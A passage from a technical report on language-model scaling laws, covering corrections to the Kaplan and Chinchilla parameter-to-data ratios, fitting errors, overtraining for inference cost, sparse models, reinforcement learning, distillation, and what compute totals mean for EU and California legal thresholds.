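Both papers find that leaving the last layer out of the parameter count contributed to the disagreement, that learning-rate decay did not, and that tuning matters. The parameter counts they recommend are nearly the same in practice. Pearce and Song favour total parameters, while Porian and colleagues count the last layer but not the input table. The two counts are equal if a model uses the same table for its input and its last layer.

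In Pearce and Song's simulation, miscounting parameters accounts for the whole gap between 0.50 and 0.73, but Porian and colleagues also needed the long warmup to explain it. The simulation could not have detected a warmup problem, because it starts from a formula fitted to well-trained models. It also includes far smaller models, for which the missing parameters matter most. Porian and colleagues' training experiments are therefore better evidence for how much each cause contributed, while the simulation explains more clearly why miscounting bends the line. Pearce and Song call the two sets of findings complementary.

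More recent work emphasizes tuning. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. But with only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings per size, no law was visible, and getting an accurate one took 256. Good settings are rarer for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. These results don't rule out the 2020 counting method as a cause of the disagreement, because Lourie and colleagues judged the laws by how well they predict loss, and a law can do that well while recommending a poor split of compute between model size and data.

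Neither 2024 paper tests the 0.50 exponent near the scale of current frontier models. Porian and colleagues' largest run used about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, and the EU threshold is 125,000 times higher. The faults the two papers found also matter less at larger scales. By Pearce and Song's formula, the embedding is about 0.1% of a model with 280 billion parameters, so leaving it out would make no practical difference to a legal count of compute. The corrections explain why the 2020 law was wrong, but the evidence that its replacement works for large models still comes mainly from Chinchilla and the other 2022 runs.

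Pearce and Song's simulation also relies on the 2022 formula's assumption that the penalties for limited model size and limited data can be added together. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested this on hundreds of runs in *Skaling* and found that increasing size and data together lowers the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. They added one exponent to the formula to account for this interaction. The best ratio of tokens to parameters under their formula moves away from the older formula's prediction as compute grows, and the two differ by a factor of 100 at frontier compute.

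### Why a wrong law fitted so well

Accounting choices and training settings distorted the results for small models, and the 2020 advice extrapolated a long way from those results. The choices seemed reasonable: Kaplan and colleagues, for example, left embedding parameters out of their model sizes because models of different depths then fell on a single line. But the distortions were largest in the smallest runs, so they changed the slope of the line rather than shifting it evenly, and the error grew as the line was extended to larger models.

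The errors did not make the fit look worse. In Porian and colleagues' reproduction, the faulty setup has an R² (the share of variation that the line explains) of 0.999 on RefinedWeb, against 0.997 for the corrected one. Long warmup and large batches made the losses of small models look too high, while the missing last layer made their compute look too low. These errors offset each other, so the resulting curve of loss against compute almost coincides with the corrected curve. Someone checking only whether the law predicted loss would have found little wrong with it.

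Porian and colleagues point out that a later study of other kinds of data found roughly the same 0.73 exponent, but that study also left the last layer out of its compute count and used a long warmup, so its agreement was weak evidence that the exponent was right.

Following the mistaken 2020 split closely wasted a lot of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates how much by treating the 2022 formula as true and changing only the split. For Gopher's compute, its version of the 2020 split is about 800 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens. (This is more lopsided than the 440 billion parameters given earlier because it ignores the gap between the ideal minimum of compute and what an efficient run uses.) To reach the same loss, that split needs about 6.5 times as much compute as the best split with the refitted constants, and about 10 times as much with the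 original constants. At 10^25 FLOP, these figures rise to about 17 and 33 times.

Similar mistakes would still be hard to spot in much of the literature. Of the 51 scaling-law papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, 15 do not explain how they counted parameters or training compute, and only 19 provide their analysis code. Only 13 include models with more than 2 billion parameters.

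## Do Chinchilla's own numbers hold up?

The 2022 study's results conflicted with each other as well as with those of the 2020 study. Hoffmann and colleagues' training curves and IsoFLOP profiles both gave about 20 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's size, but their fitted formula gave about 70. Besiroglu and colleagues traced this to errors in the formula's published constants. With corrected constants, the formula also gives about 20. Researchers have more recently questioned the IsoFLOP method and the shape of the formula. Those doubts matter less for dividing compute between model size and training data than for predicting the resulting loss.

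### Refitting the published formula

Besiroglu and colleagues recovered the training results from a scatter plot in the 2022 paper. Each dot represents a trained model. Its position gives the compute and the number of parameters, which together determine the number of tokens, and its colour gives the loss. The paper's file stored the plot as drawing instructions, so the team could read off each dot's coordinates. The losses were less precise, accurate only to about 0.01, because the colour scale has 256 shades for losses from 2 to 5. The team recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs and set aside five that had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and unusually high losses.

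They then fitted the same formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, to the remaining 240 runs. The last two rows of the table follow from the constants.

| | 2022, as printed | 2022, unrounded | Refit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 (125) |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 (1,293) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |
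| Log-likelihood (higher is a better fit) | 562 | 838 | 880 |
| Best size grows as | C^0.45 | C^0.46 | C^0.51 |
| Best tokens per parameter at 10^25 FLOP | 122 | 76 | 17 |

The differences in E and β are far too large to be due to chance, while those in A, B and α are within the statistical error. Including the five outliers raises the floor E to 1.89 and β to 0.45, and makes B almost impossible to estimate (12,530, with a standard error of 61,650). Yet the recommended scaling barely changes, since the exponent for model size stays at 0.51 and the best ratio rises only to about 26 tokens per parameter.

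Rounding caused most of the poor fit. The 2022 paper prints β as 0.28, but comments in its source file give 0.2849. Using the unrounded value closes 87% of the gap in log-likelihood. For a model trained on 100 billion tokens, the rounded value raises the predicted penalty for limited data by about 13%, or 0.04 nats, which is half the difference between Chinchilla and Gopher on WikiText-103.

Early stopping caused the rest of the problem and most of the bad advice. Fitting software adjusts the constants step by step and stops when the improvements become too small. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the error over their runs instead of summing it, which made each improvement hundreds of times smaller, so the software stopped before it reached the best constants. Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the study's lead authors, confirmed this after the first version of the replication came out.

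The same fault explains why the 2022 paper reported such precise results. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by refitting the formula to random resamples of their runs, but each refit also stopped almost where it started, so the constants barely varied. The resulting confidence interval for the size exponent was 0.454 to 0.455. (The paper's unrounded constants imply 0.4565, which is outside that interval.) Besiroglu and colleagues found a standard error of 0.018, which gives an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times wider than the reported one. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so making the interval 50 times narrower takes 2,500 (50²) times as many runs. Starting from 240 runs, that is 600,000. (Without rounding, the ratio of the widths is 46 and the total is about 500,000.) Hoffmann and colleagues probably had between 400 and 500 runs.

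With realistic uncertainty, the recommended ratio of training tokens to parameters is much less precise. For models trained with 10^26 FLOP or more, the refit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

### Checking the replication

*Chinchilla Scaling: A replication using the pdf* (2024), a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code, repeated Besiroglu and colleagues' data recovery and got model sizes that differed from theirs by about 10%. The plot's size axis has no tick marks, so they had inferred the scale from the positions of the printed labels. The post argued that they had misjudged the middle of each label. Refitting with the post's sizes raised A from 514 to 548.5 and left the other constants almost unchanged.

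That correction was probably unnecessary. It assumed that a dashed line on the plot marked 40 billion parameters. After corresponding with Besiroglu and Erdil, the author updated the post to say that the line is at 39.554 billion and that this is enough to produce the 10% difference. That position of the line also implies that each factor of ten on the axis spans 97.42 drawing units, the spacing the replication already used.

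Schaeffer and colleagues found an ambiguity in the 2022 paper's model sizes, but it does little to weaken the 20-token rule. None of the 50 listed models has the size that its published dimensions imply, and the average difference is 7.4%. Counting five blocks of parameters in each attention layer instead of the usual four reproduces 44 of the 50 reported sizes.

The researchers then deliberately distorted the model sizes to see which errors would change the result. Multiplying every size by the same factor changes the recommended ratio but leaves it steady as compute grows. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters has a larger effect, because it changes small models proportionally more than large ones. Shifts of up to about 40 million parameters in either direction moved α between 0.20 and 0.48, and the best ratio then rose or fell with compute. Leaving out the embeddings caused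 this kind of error in 2020. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can still rely on Chinchilla's advice. Their tests support that conclusion for errors in model size, but they assume that the formula has the right form.

Other scaling laws are often hard to check this way because papers don't provide the necessary material. Li and colleagues' survey, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, covers 51 papers. Of these, 45 state a quantified law, but only 17 provide the models' scores or checkpoints, and only 28 describe the fitting step, where Chinchilla's most consequential error occurred. Most of the papers that report how many data points they used had fewer than 50. The survey includes a checklist of details that future papers should report.

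Other researchers had built on the faulty constants. Besiroglu and colleagues list studies of inference costs and of the carbon footprint of training, a widely read blog post on whether developers would run out of text, and some of Epoch AI's own work, including an upper bound on the compute needed to train a model that could replace human researchers. They warn that many of these results might need revising.

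### Bias in the IsoFLOP method

The IsoFLOP method uses a fitted parabola to find the best model size at each compute budget, which avoids the five-constant formula. Czech and colleagues showed that the method can give the wrong answer even when the data contain no noise.

One reason is that the true curve is lopsided unless α and β are equal, with loss rising faster on one side of the optimum than on the other. A parabola is symmetrical, so its lowest point is slightly off the true one. This makes every recommended size wrong by the same factor at every budget, but leaves the exponent correct. With Chinchilla's published exponents, the effect is small. If researchers test sizes from one-sixteenth to 16 times the optimum and extrapolate to 10^24 FLOP, they underestimate the best number of tokens by about 5%.

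Testing the wrong range of model sizes can cause larger errors. Researchers have to guess the optimal size before they start. If their guesses drift further from it as compute budgets grow, the fitted exponent is wrong too, and the error increases with extrapolation. Czech and colleagues see signs of this drift in the published curves for Chinchilla, Meta's Llama 3 and models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

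To estimate the cost, they recovered Meta's data points from the Llama 3 report. Their parabola fit gave an exponent of 0.5368 for the number of tokens, which matches Meta's published 0.537. At 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the budget of the largest Llama 3 model, the parabolas recommend about 60% more tokens than the fitted formula does. If the formula is right, following the parabolas wastes 6.5% of the budget, or about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Czech and colleagues put this at $1.4 million, with a 90% interval of $412,000 to $2.9 million. (That price implies a chip speed about twice what an NVIDIA H100 reaches in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic. At the 16-bit speed, the cost would be nearer $2.8 million.)

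Removing budgets where the tested sizes were badly off-centre or the curve was too flat to have a clear minimum nearly eliminates the waste. The same cleaning reduces it from 37.9% to 12.5% on Chinchilla's own data, extrapolated to Chinchilla's budget. So the method can work if researchers choose the tested sizes well, but the Chinchilla study, which introduced it, was more exposed to the bias than Llama 3 was.

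Czech and colleagues recommend fitting the formula directly, but they warn that this can go wrong. In a simulated example, the quality of the fit was hundreds of billions of times more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. The least sensitive directions were mostly changes to A and B, so software can easily stop while those two are still far from their best values. Czech and colleagues avoid this by searching only over α and β and using ordinary linear regression to find the best E, A and B for each pair.

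### A formula in which size and data interact

A careful fit does not help if the formula has the wrong shape. Videau and colleagues, whose evidence against simply adding the size and data penalties comes from 404 training runs in a collection called Farseer, proposed the formula

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

The formula is the same as Chinchilla's when k = 1, and when k is below 1, model size and data reinforce each other. The best fit was k = 0.41 on Farseer and 0.31 on 134 runs done for the paper.

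Videau and colleagues tested both formulas on runs larger than any used in the fit. On their own three largest runs, Chinchilla's formula missed the loss by 5.2% on average and the new formula by 0.7%. The advantage was much smaller on Farseer's largest runs, where Chinchilla's formula missed by 2.5% and the new one by 2.3%. On the original Chinchilla data, k was 0.77 and the two formulas were about equally accurate. The interaction is therefore well supported, but its strength varies between collections of runs. Videau and colleagues suggest that differences in data and training settings partly explain this variation.

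The appendix figures show a much smaller effect on the recommended split than the 100-fold gap in the main text. For 2 × 10^25 FLOP, Chinchilla's formula fitted to the Farseer runs gives an optimum of about 380 tokens per parameter, while the new formula gives 20 to 40, a gap of roughly 10- to 19-fold. That budget is nearly 5,000 times the largest run in the main Farseer grid. The direction of the trend is also uncertain. As compute grows, the new formula's best ratio falls on Farseer but rises on the researchers' own runs, so the formula does not give a universal ratio to replace 20.

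### The cost of a wrong split at 10^25 FLOP

We can use the refitted constants to calculate how much compute a developer would have wasted by following the faulty formula's 70 tokens per parameter instead of 20. At the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, C = 6ND gives N × D = 1.67 × 10^24. At r tokens per parameter, D = rN, so N = √(1.67 × 10^24 / r).

| | 20 tokens per parameter | 70 tokens per parameter |
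|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 289 billion | 154 billion |
| Tokens | 5.8 trillion | 10.8 trillion |
| Size penalty, 482.01/N^0.3478 | 0.0498 | 0.0619 |
| Data penalty, 2,085.43/D^0.3658 | 0.0448 | 0.0356 |
| Loss above the floor | 0.0946 | 0.0975 |

The total losses are 1.912 and 1.915, so the mistake raises the loss by just 0.003 nats. To turn that into compute, keep the ratio at 20 and shrink the budget until the loss is equally bad. Size and data each grow as the square root of compute, so the two penalties fall as C^−0.174 and C^−0.183, or about C^−0.178 together. The loss above the floor needs to rise by a factor of 0.0975/0.0946, or 1.031:

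C = 10^25 × 1.031^(−1/0.178) ≈ 8.4 × 10^24

A developer using 20 tokens per parameter could thus get the same result with 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so a developer using 70 wastes 16% of the budget. To match the model trained at 20 tokens per parameter on the full budget, the developer using 70 would need about 19% more compute.

The next table puts the other disputes on the same scale. The Farseer rows use Videau and colleagues' rounded constants, which give a best ratio of about 34. The last row is the estimate from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* described earlier.

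| Mistake | Compute needed for the same loss |
|---|---|
| Following the parabolas at Llama 3's budget | 1.07 times |
| 70 tokens per parameter instead of 20, at 10^25 FLOP | 1.19 times |
| Following the parabolas at Chinchilla's budget, before cleaning the data | 1.6 times |
| 380 tokens per parameter instead of 34, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, on Farseer | 1.6 times |
| A ratio 100 times too high or too low, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, on Farseer | 5 to 6 times |
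| Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 split, at 10^25 FLOP | about 17 times |

For a legislator choosing between the two main legal thresholds, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, it makes little difference whether the best ratio is 20 or 70 tokens per parameter. The remaining uncertainty in the refit also matters little. If its central estimate is right, training at either end of the range from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter would take at most about 19% more compute at 10^26 FLOP. It would take about 13 such increases, multiplied together, to equal the tenfold gap between the thresholds. Even a hundredfold error in the ratio would raise the compute needed by less than a factor of ten, and only the 2020 split would raise it by more.

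### Predicting the loss is much harder

Each of these figures depends on its formula being correct. The formulas give fairly similar results for the best split because the split depends on the balance between the size and data penalties. Predicting the actual loss also requires the floor, which the experiments do not determine well.

For a budget of 10^25 FLOP, the lowest loss is 1.84 with the unrounded 2022 constants and 1.91 with the refitted ones, even though both sets were fitted to the same experiments. According to the refitted formula, reaching 1.84 would take roughly 5 × 10^28 FLOP, nearly 5,000 times as much.

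Part of that gap comes from the 2022 fitting error, but careful fits also differ on the floor. On the recovered Chinchilla runs, Besiroglu and colleagues get 1.82 or 1.89, depending on how they treat the five outliers. Videau and colleagues get 1.91 with Chinchilla's formula and 1.85 with their own. In the refit, limited model size and limited data together add only 0.095 to the loss at 10^25 FLOP, about the same as the spread between these floors. On Farseer, the new formula lowers the floor from 0.45 to 0.03. Videau and colleagues do not conclude that text is almost perfectly predictable, because none of their runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so the data cannot distinguish a constant floor from a penalty that shrinks very slowly.

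Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much forecasts from equally good fits can differ. They fitted the standard formula in the usual way to four sets of training runs, including Chinchilla's and Llama 3's, and searched for other constants that fitted each set at least as well. They then compared the forecasts at 300 times the largest run, with 20 tokens per parameter. Reaching the same loss would take 14 to 146 times as much compute under the most pessimistic fit as under the most optimistic, depending on the dataset.

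Better fitting would remove some of this spread, since the usual procedure left fitting errors 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. It might not remove all of it, because two fits to deliberately ambiguous artificial data still differed by a factor of 75 when both were within 1% of the lowest possible error. The Chinchilla runs in the data also stop at 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and even 300 times that is less than a tenth of the EU threshold.

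A factor of 14 to 146 is larger than the gap between the EU's threshold and California's. It would matter to a legislator who picked a worrying level of loss and used a scaling law to find the matching amount of compute, because constants that fit the experiments equally well could give either 10^25 FLOP or 10^26. It doesn't affect a provider that only has to count its operations, since that count doesn't depend on any fitted constant.

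## Why do developers now depart from the compute-optimal recipe?

Training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. That recipe does not account for the compute needed to run the finished model, which is about 2N operations for every token it processes or generates, where N is the number of parameters. A smaller model trained for longer takes more compute to reach the same loss but less to run, and if the model is heavily used, the saving can exceed the extra training compute. Many developers therefore overtrain, using more tokens than is compute-optimal. They have also adopted sparse models, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and distillation, which the Chinchilla formula does not describe.

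### Adding the cost of serving users

Hoffmann and colleagues fixed the compute and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned the problem around. They fixed the loss and looked for the model that reaches it with the least compute over its whole life:

total compute = 6ND + 2NI

Here I is the number of tokens the model will process for its users. Adding this term changes the balance between size and data. Without serving, the best split satisfies αA/N^α = βB/D^β. With serving, the condition becomes

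αA/N^α = (1 + I/3D) × βB/D^β

An extra parameter adds compute when the model is used as well as when it is trained, so it has to lower the loss more to be worthwhile. If the model will serve far fewer tokens than it was trained on, the added compute is small relative to training and the Chinchilla recipe still holds. If it will serve three times as many tokens as it was trained on, a 1% increase in parameters has to lower the loss twice as much as a 1% increase in training tokens.

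Suppose a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens. Sardana and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on more text would save 17% of the total compute. They used the 2022 constants, which already recommend too much data. With Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted constants, the saving is larger:

| | Compute-optimal training | Lowest total compute |
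|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 13 billion | 6.1 billion |
| Tokens | 260 billion | 740 billion |
| Training compute | 2.0 × 10^22 | 2.7 × 10^22 |
| Serving compute | 5.2 × 10^22 | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| Total | 7.2 × 10^22 | 5.1 × 10^22 |

Training takes a third more compute, serving takes less than half as much, and the total falls by 29%.

Departing from the compute-optimal recipe can save a much larger share of money than of operations. A model generates its answer one token at a time, which leaves most of a chip's arithmetic units idle. Sardana and colleagues assume that chips reach 50% of their top speed in training but 1% when generating text. For a model of Chinchilla's size and quality that serves 2 trillion tokens, the compute-optimal recipe takes 1.3% more operations than the design that needs the fewest, but it costs 36% more than the cheapest design.

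Sardana and colleagues also tested whether small models eventually stop improving as they train on more text. They trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, using between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling, though only the smallest model was trained on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter. The improvement was slower than the usual fits suggest. A formula fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter overestimated how much further data would help.

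### Llama 3 at 8 billion and 405 billion parameters

Meta's Llama 3 family includes a heavily overtrained model and one that is close to compute-optimal. The smallest has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

Meta (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 tokens per parameter. For nearly the same compute, Hoffmann and colleagues' IsoFLOP profiles give an optimum of 67 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion tokens. Meta put the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data for an 8-billion-parameter model at about 200 billion tokens, but found that the model was still improving at 15 trillion. It acknowledged that a larger model could match the small one with less training compute, but preferred the small one because it is much more efficient to run.

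*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used its own scaling laws to choose a roughly compute-optimal size for the largest model. The table compares the two. The penalties are the increases in loss under Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, and they are only a rough guide because Meta used different text.

| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 15 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
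| Tokens per parameter | 1,875 | 39 |
| Training compute | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.173 | 0.044 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 69.4% | 87.3% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 51.9% | 73.8% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32.8% | 51.1% |

The two models processed almost the same amount of text, so nearly all the predicted difference in loss comes from size.

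By the same formula, a model with 34 billion parameters and 640 billion training tokens would match the 8B model's loss with 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fifth of the training compute, but it would need more than four times as many operations for each token served. The 8B model therefore recovers its extra training compute after serving about 11 trillion tokens. If an operation costs 50 times as much in generation as in training, the model recovers its extra training cost after only about 230 billion tokens, which a service generating five billion tokens a day would reach in under seven weeks. The true break-even point is probably later, because Sardana and colleagues' results suggest that the formula underestimates the loss of models trained on this much data.

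### Counting compute in sparse models

Llama 3 is dense, meaning that it uses every parameter to process every token. A sparse, or mixture-of-experts, model uses only some of its parameters for each token, because many of its layers are divided into blocks called experts. In each of these layers, a small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores. In Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, the router picks 16 of 896 experts, and two more process every token. Its Hugging Face model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion active parameters out of 2.8 trillion.

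Both the forward and the backward pass use only the chosen experts, so the N in 6ND is the number of active parameters. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion, and 14.8 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters instead would give 6.0 × 10^25 operations, 18 times as many. The hardware figures show that the smaller total is right. DeepSeek, the model's Chinese developer, used 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining. Performing 3.3 × 10^24 operations in that time takes 343 trillion per second on each of its H800 chips, about a third of their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The larger total would take 6,200 trillion per second, about three times their top speed even in 8-bit arithmetic.

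A sparse model's compute use depends on its active parameters, but the inactive ones still contribute to its ability. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi trained a dense model with 32 billion parameters and a sparse one with 36 billion, of which about 4.7 billion are active, on the same 22 trillion tokens. The sparse model matched the dense one or came within a few points of it on every benchmark, with about one-seventh of the pretraining compute. Sparsity may not fully explain this result, because the sparse model also had two new attention components that the dense one lacked. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) likewise finds that, in Alibaba's Qwen family, sparse models score higher on a knowledge benchmark than dense models with the same number of active parameters.

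Sparse models also make "overtrained" ambiguous. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* dataset lists DeepSeek-V3 at 22 tokens per total parameter, almost exactly the Chinchilla ratio, and 400 per active parameter, 20 times that ratio. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to dense models, so it provides no basis for choosing between the two figures.

The next table compares models from 2025 and 2026, counting only active parameters and pretraining tokens. The Qwen3 figures come from *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, and those for Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, from *Kimi K2* (2025). DeepSeek's figures come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). (K2-Horizon is unrelated to Kimi K2.)

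| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter | 6ND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (2025) | 1.7 billion | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 21,000 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 8 billion | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 480 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 2,500 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
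| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 670 | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| K2-Horizon 32B (2026) | 32 billion | 32 billion | 22 trillion | 680 | 4.3 × 10^24 |
| K2-Horizon 36B-A4B (2026) | 4.7 billion | 36 billion | 22 trillion | 4,700 | 6.2 × 10^23 |

All seven models were trained on far more than 20 tokens per active parameter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported in August 2025 that this ratio had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022 among models with downloadable weights. Qwen3-1.7B's ratio is about twice the highest that Sardana and colleagues tested.

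These totals are approximate. The K2-Horizon parameter counts leave out the output layer, which Porian and colleagues showed matters in small models. Including it adds about 14% to the sparse model's compute and 4% to the dense model's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total of 9.7 × 10^24 is only 3% below the EU threshold of 10^25. The formula omits post-training and the compute used to relate tokens to one another, so it doesn't show whether the full total exceeds the threshold.

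### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing software, and a program or another model scores the result. Training then makes successful behaviour more likely. A law fitted to next-token loss cannot predict the outcome of this training, because the model is now trained to complete tasks rather than to predict existing text.

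The 6ND formula undercounts compute when a model trains on text it generated. Generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on it takes 6N, for a total of 8N. If the developer generates four attempts and trains on only one, each training token takes 4 × 2N + 6N, or 14N, and 6ND misses more than half of this work. A developer who instead estimates compute from chip-hours can overestimate it by assuming the usual training speed, because chips perform far fewer operations per hour when they generate text.

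Parallel training further complicates the compute count. For the largest K2-Horizon model, which has 375 billion parameters, the team used reinforcement learning to train five specialists, covering search, office work, tool use, science and instruction following. It then merged their weights into one model, which took only minutes. The reinforcement learning took 4.7 days, measured along the longest chain of steps. Several specialists trained at the same time, so the elapsed time understates the compute used.

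### Inference compute as a substitute for training

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to reason at length before it answers, and users can then choose how much compute to use on a question. DeepSeek tested both V4 models with no reasoning (a limit of 8,000 tokens), "High" effort (128,000) and "Max" effort (384,000). Each model had the same trained parameters at all three settings.

| Test | Flash, none | Flash, Max | Pro, none | Pro, High | Pro, Max |
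|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 8.1% | 34.8% | 7.7% | 34.5% | 37.7% |
| HMMT, February 2026 (competition mathematics) | 40.8% | 94.8% | 31.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| Apex (very hard mathematics) | 1.0% | 33.0% | 0.4% | 27.4% | 38.3% |
| SimpleQA-Verified (facts from memory) | 23.1% | 34.1% | 45.0% | 46.2% | 57.9% |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 49.1% | 56.9% | 59.1% | 63.3% | 67.9% |

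Flash used about a quarter of Pro's pretraining compute, but at Max effort it equals or slightly beats Pro at High effort on the first three tests. Longer reasoning therefore makes up for a roughly fourfold difference in pretraining compute on these tests. On SimpleQA-Verified, however, Flash at Max effort still scores well below Pro with no reasoning. Reasoning helps a model work out an answer, but it is much less help with a fact the model never learned. Pro, the larger model, also does better on command-line tasks.

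This makes a single exchange rate between training and inference compute implausible. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a popular hypothesis that performance stays the same when inference compute is halved and training compute is doubled. The DeepSeek results are compatible with some exchange rate of this kind for mathematics, but not with the same rate for factual recall.

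Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, looked at a different way to spend inference compute: asking the model the same question many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A smaller model can make proportionally more attempts at a problem with the same compute, so a 7-billion-parameter model gets ten attempts for every one by a 70-billion-parameter model. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. The gain depends on how the successes are distributed across problems. A model that always solves one problem in five and never solves the others still scores 20% after ten attempts. Roberts and colleagues therefore modelled how difficulty varies across problems.

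They fitted two joint laws for model size, training tokens and number of attempts to 106 models, one predicting a form of loss and the other accuracy. Under both laws, the optimal models are much smaller and more overtrained than under Chinchilla. The team then trained such models, which beat the Chinchilla-style ones at the same inference budget, both before and after fine-tuning. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters and the tasks were simple, so the team's forecasts for 10^25 FLOP are a long extrapolation. The measure also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right. This works for code with automatic tests or proofs that a computer can check, but for other questions someone still has to pick out the correct answer.

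### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so the student benefits from compute that its own 6ND total does not include. DeepSeek transferred reasoning ability to V3 from a model in its R1 series, which specialises in long reasoning. V3's post-training took 5,000 of its 2.788 million chip-hours, or 0.2%. These figures exclude earlier research and experiments. Meta used Llama 3 405B to improve the smaller Llama 3 models in post-training, so the 8B model benefited from a teacher trained with 53 times as much compute.

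For V4, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then combined them into a single student model through distillation. The student generates its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards those of the specialists. Training the specialists, generating the student's answers and computing the specialists' token probabilities therefore all contribute to the final model, in addition to its pretraining.

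Developers can also use model-written text in pretraining. The K2-Horizon team produced about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for this purpose. Generating that much text with a hypothetical model with 30 billion active parameters would take 2 × (30 × 10^9) × 10^13, or 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about as much as the whole pretraining of the sparse 36-billion-parameter model. The formula does not determine whether a compute total should include such work, which is a legal question as well as a technical one.

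### One compute total, very different capabilities

Because of these methods, a compute total no longer indicates a model's ability, even roughly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was pretrained with 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and its Apex score ranges from 0.4% to 38.3% depending on how long it reasons. The sparse K2-Horizon model used about as much pretraining compute as Chinchilla but nearly matches a dense 2026 model that used seven times as much.

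Models trained with very different amounts of compute can also perform alike. Llama 3 405B took about 12 times DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute, but they score nearly the same on MMLU, at 88.6% and 88.5%. DeepSeek-V3 is ahead on GPQA, with 59.1% against 51.1%, and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with 75.9% against 73.3%. Llama 3 405B's training compute is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute is a third of it.

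## How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall?

Researchers describe savings like DeepSeek-V3's over Llama 3 405B as gains in algorithmic efficiency, meaning that the same performance takes less training compute with hardware held fixed. They usually report the trend as the factor by which the compute needed falls each year. If a score takes 10^24 FLOP one year and 2.5 × 10^23 the next, the factor is 4. Some instead give a halving time, which is 12 × ln 2 / ln g months for a yearly factor of g. A factor of 4 means the compute needed halves every six months.

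Central estimates have the required compute falling by a factor of about 2 to about 60 a year. The estimates differ partly because the data are noisy and partly because researchers hold different things fixed: the loss on Wikipedia text, a score on modern benchmarks, or the performance of one particular older network.

### Regression on published models

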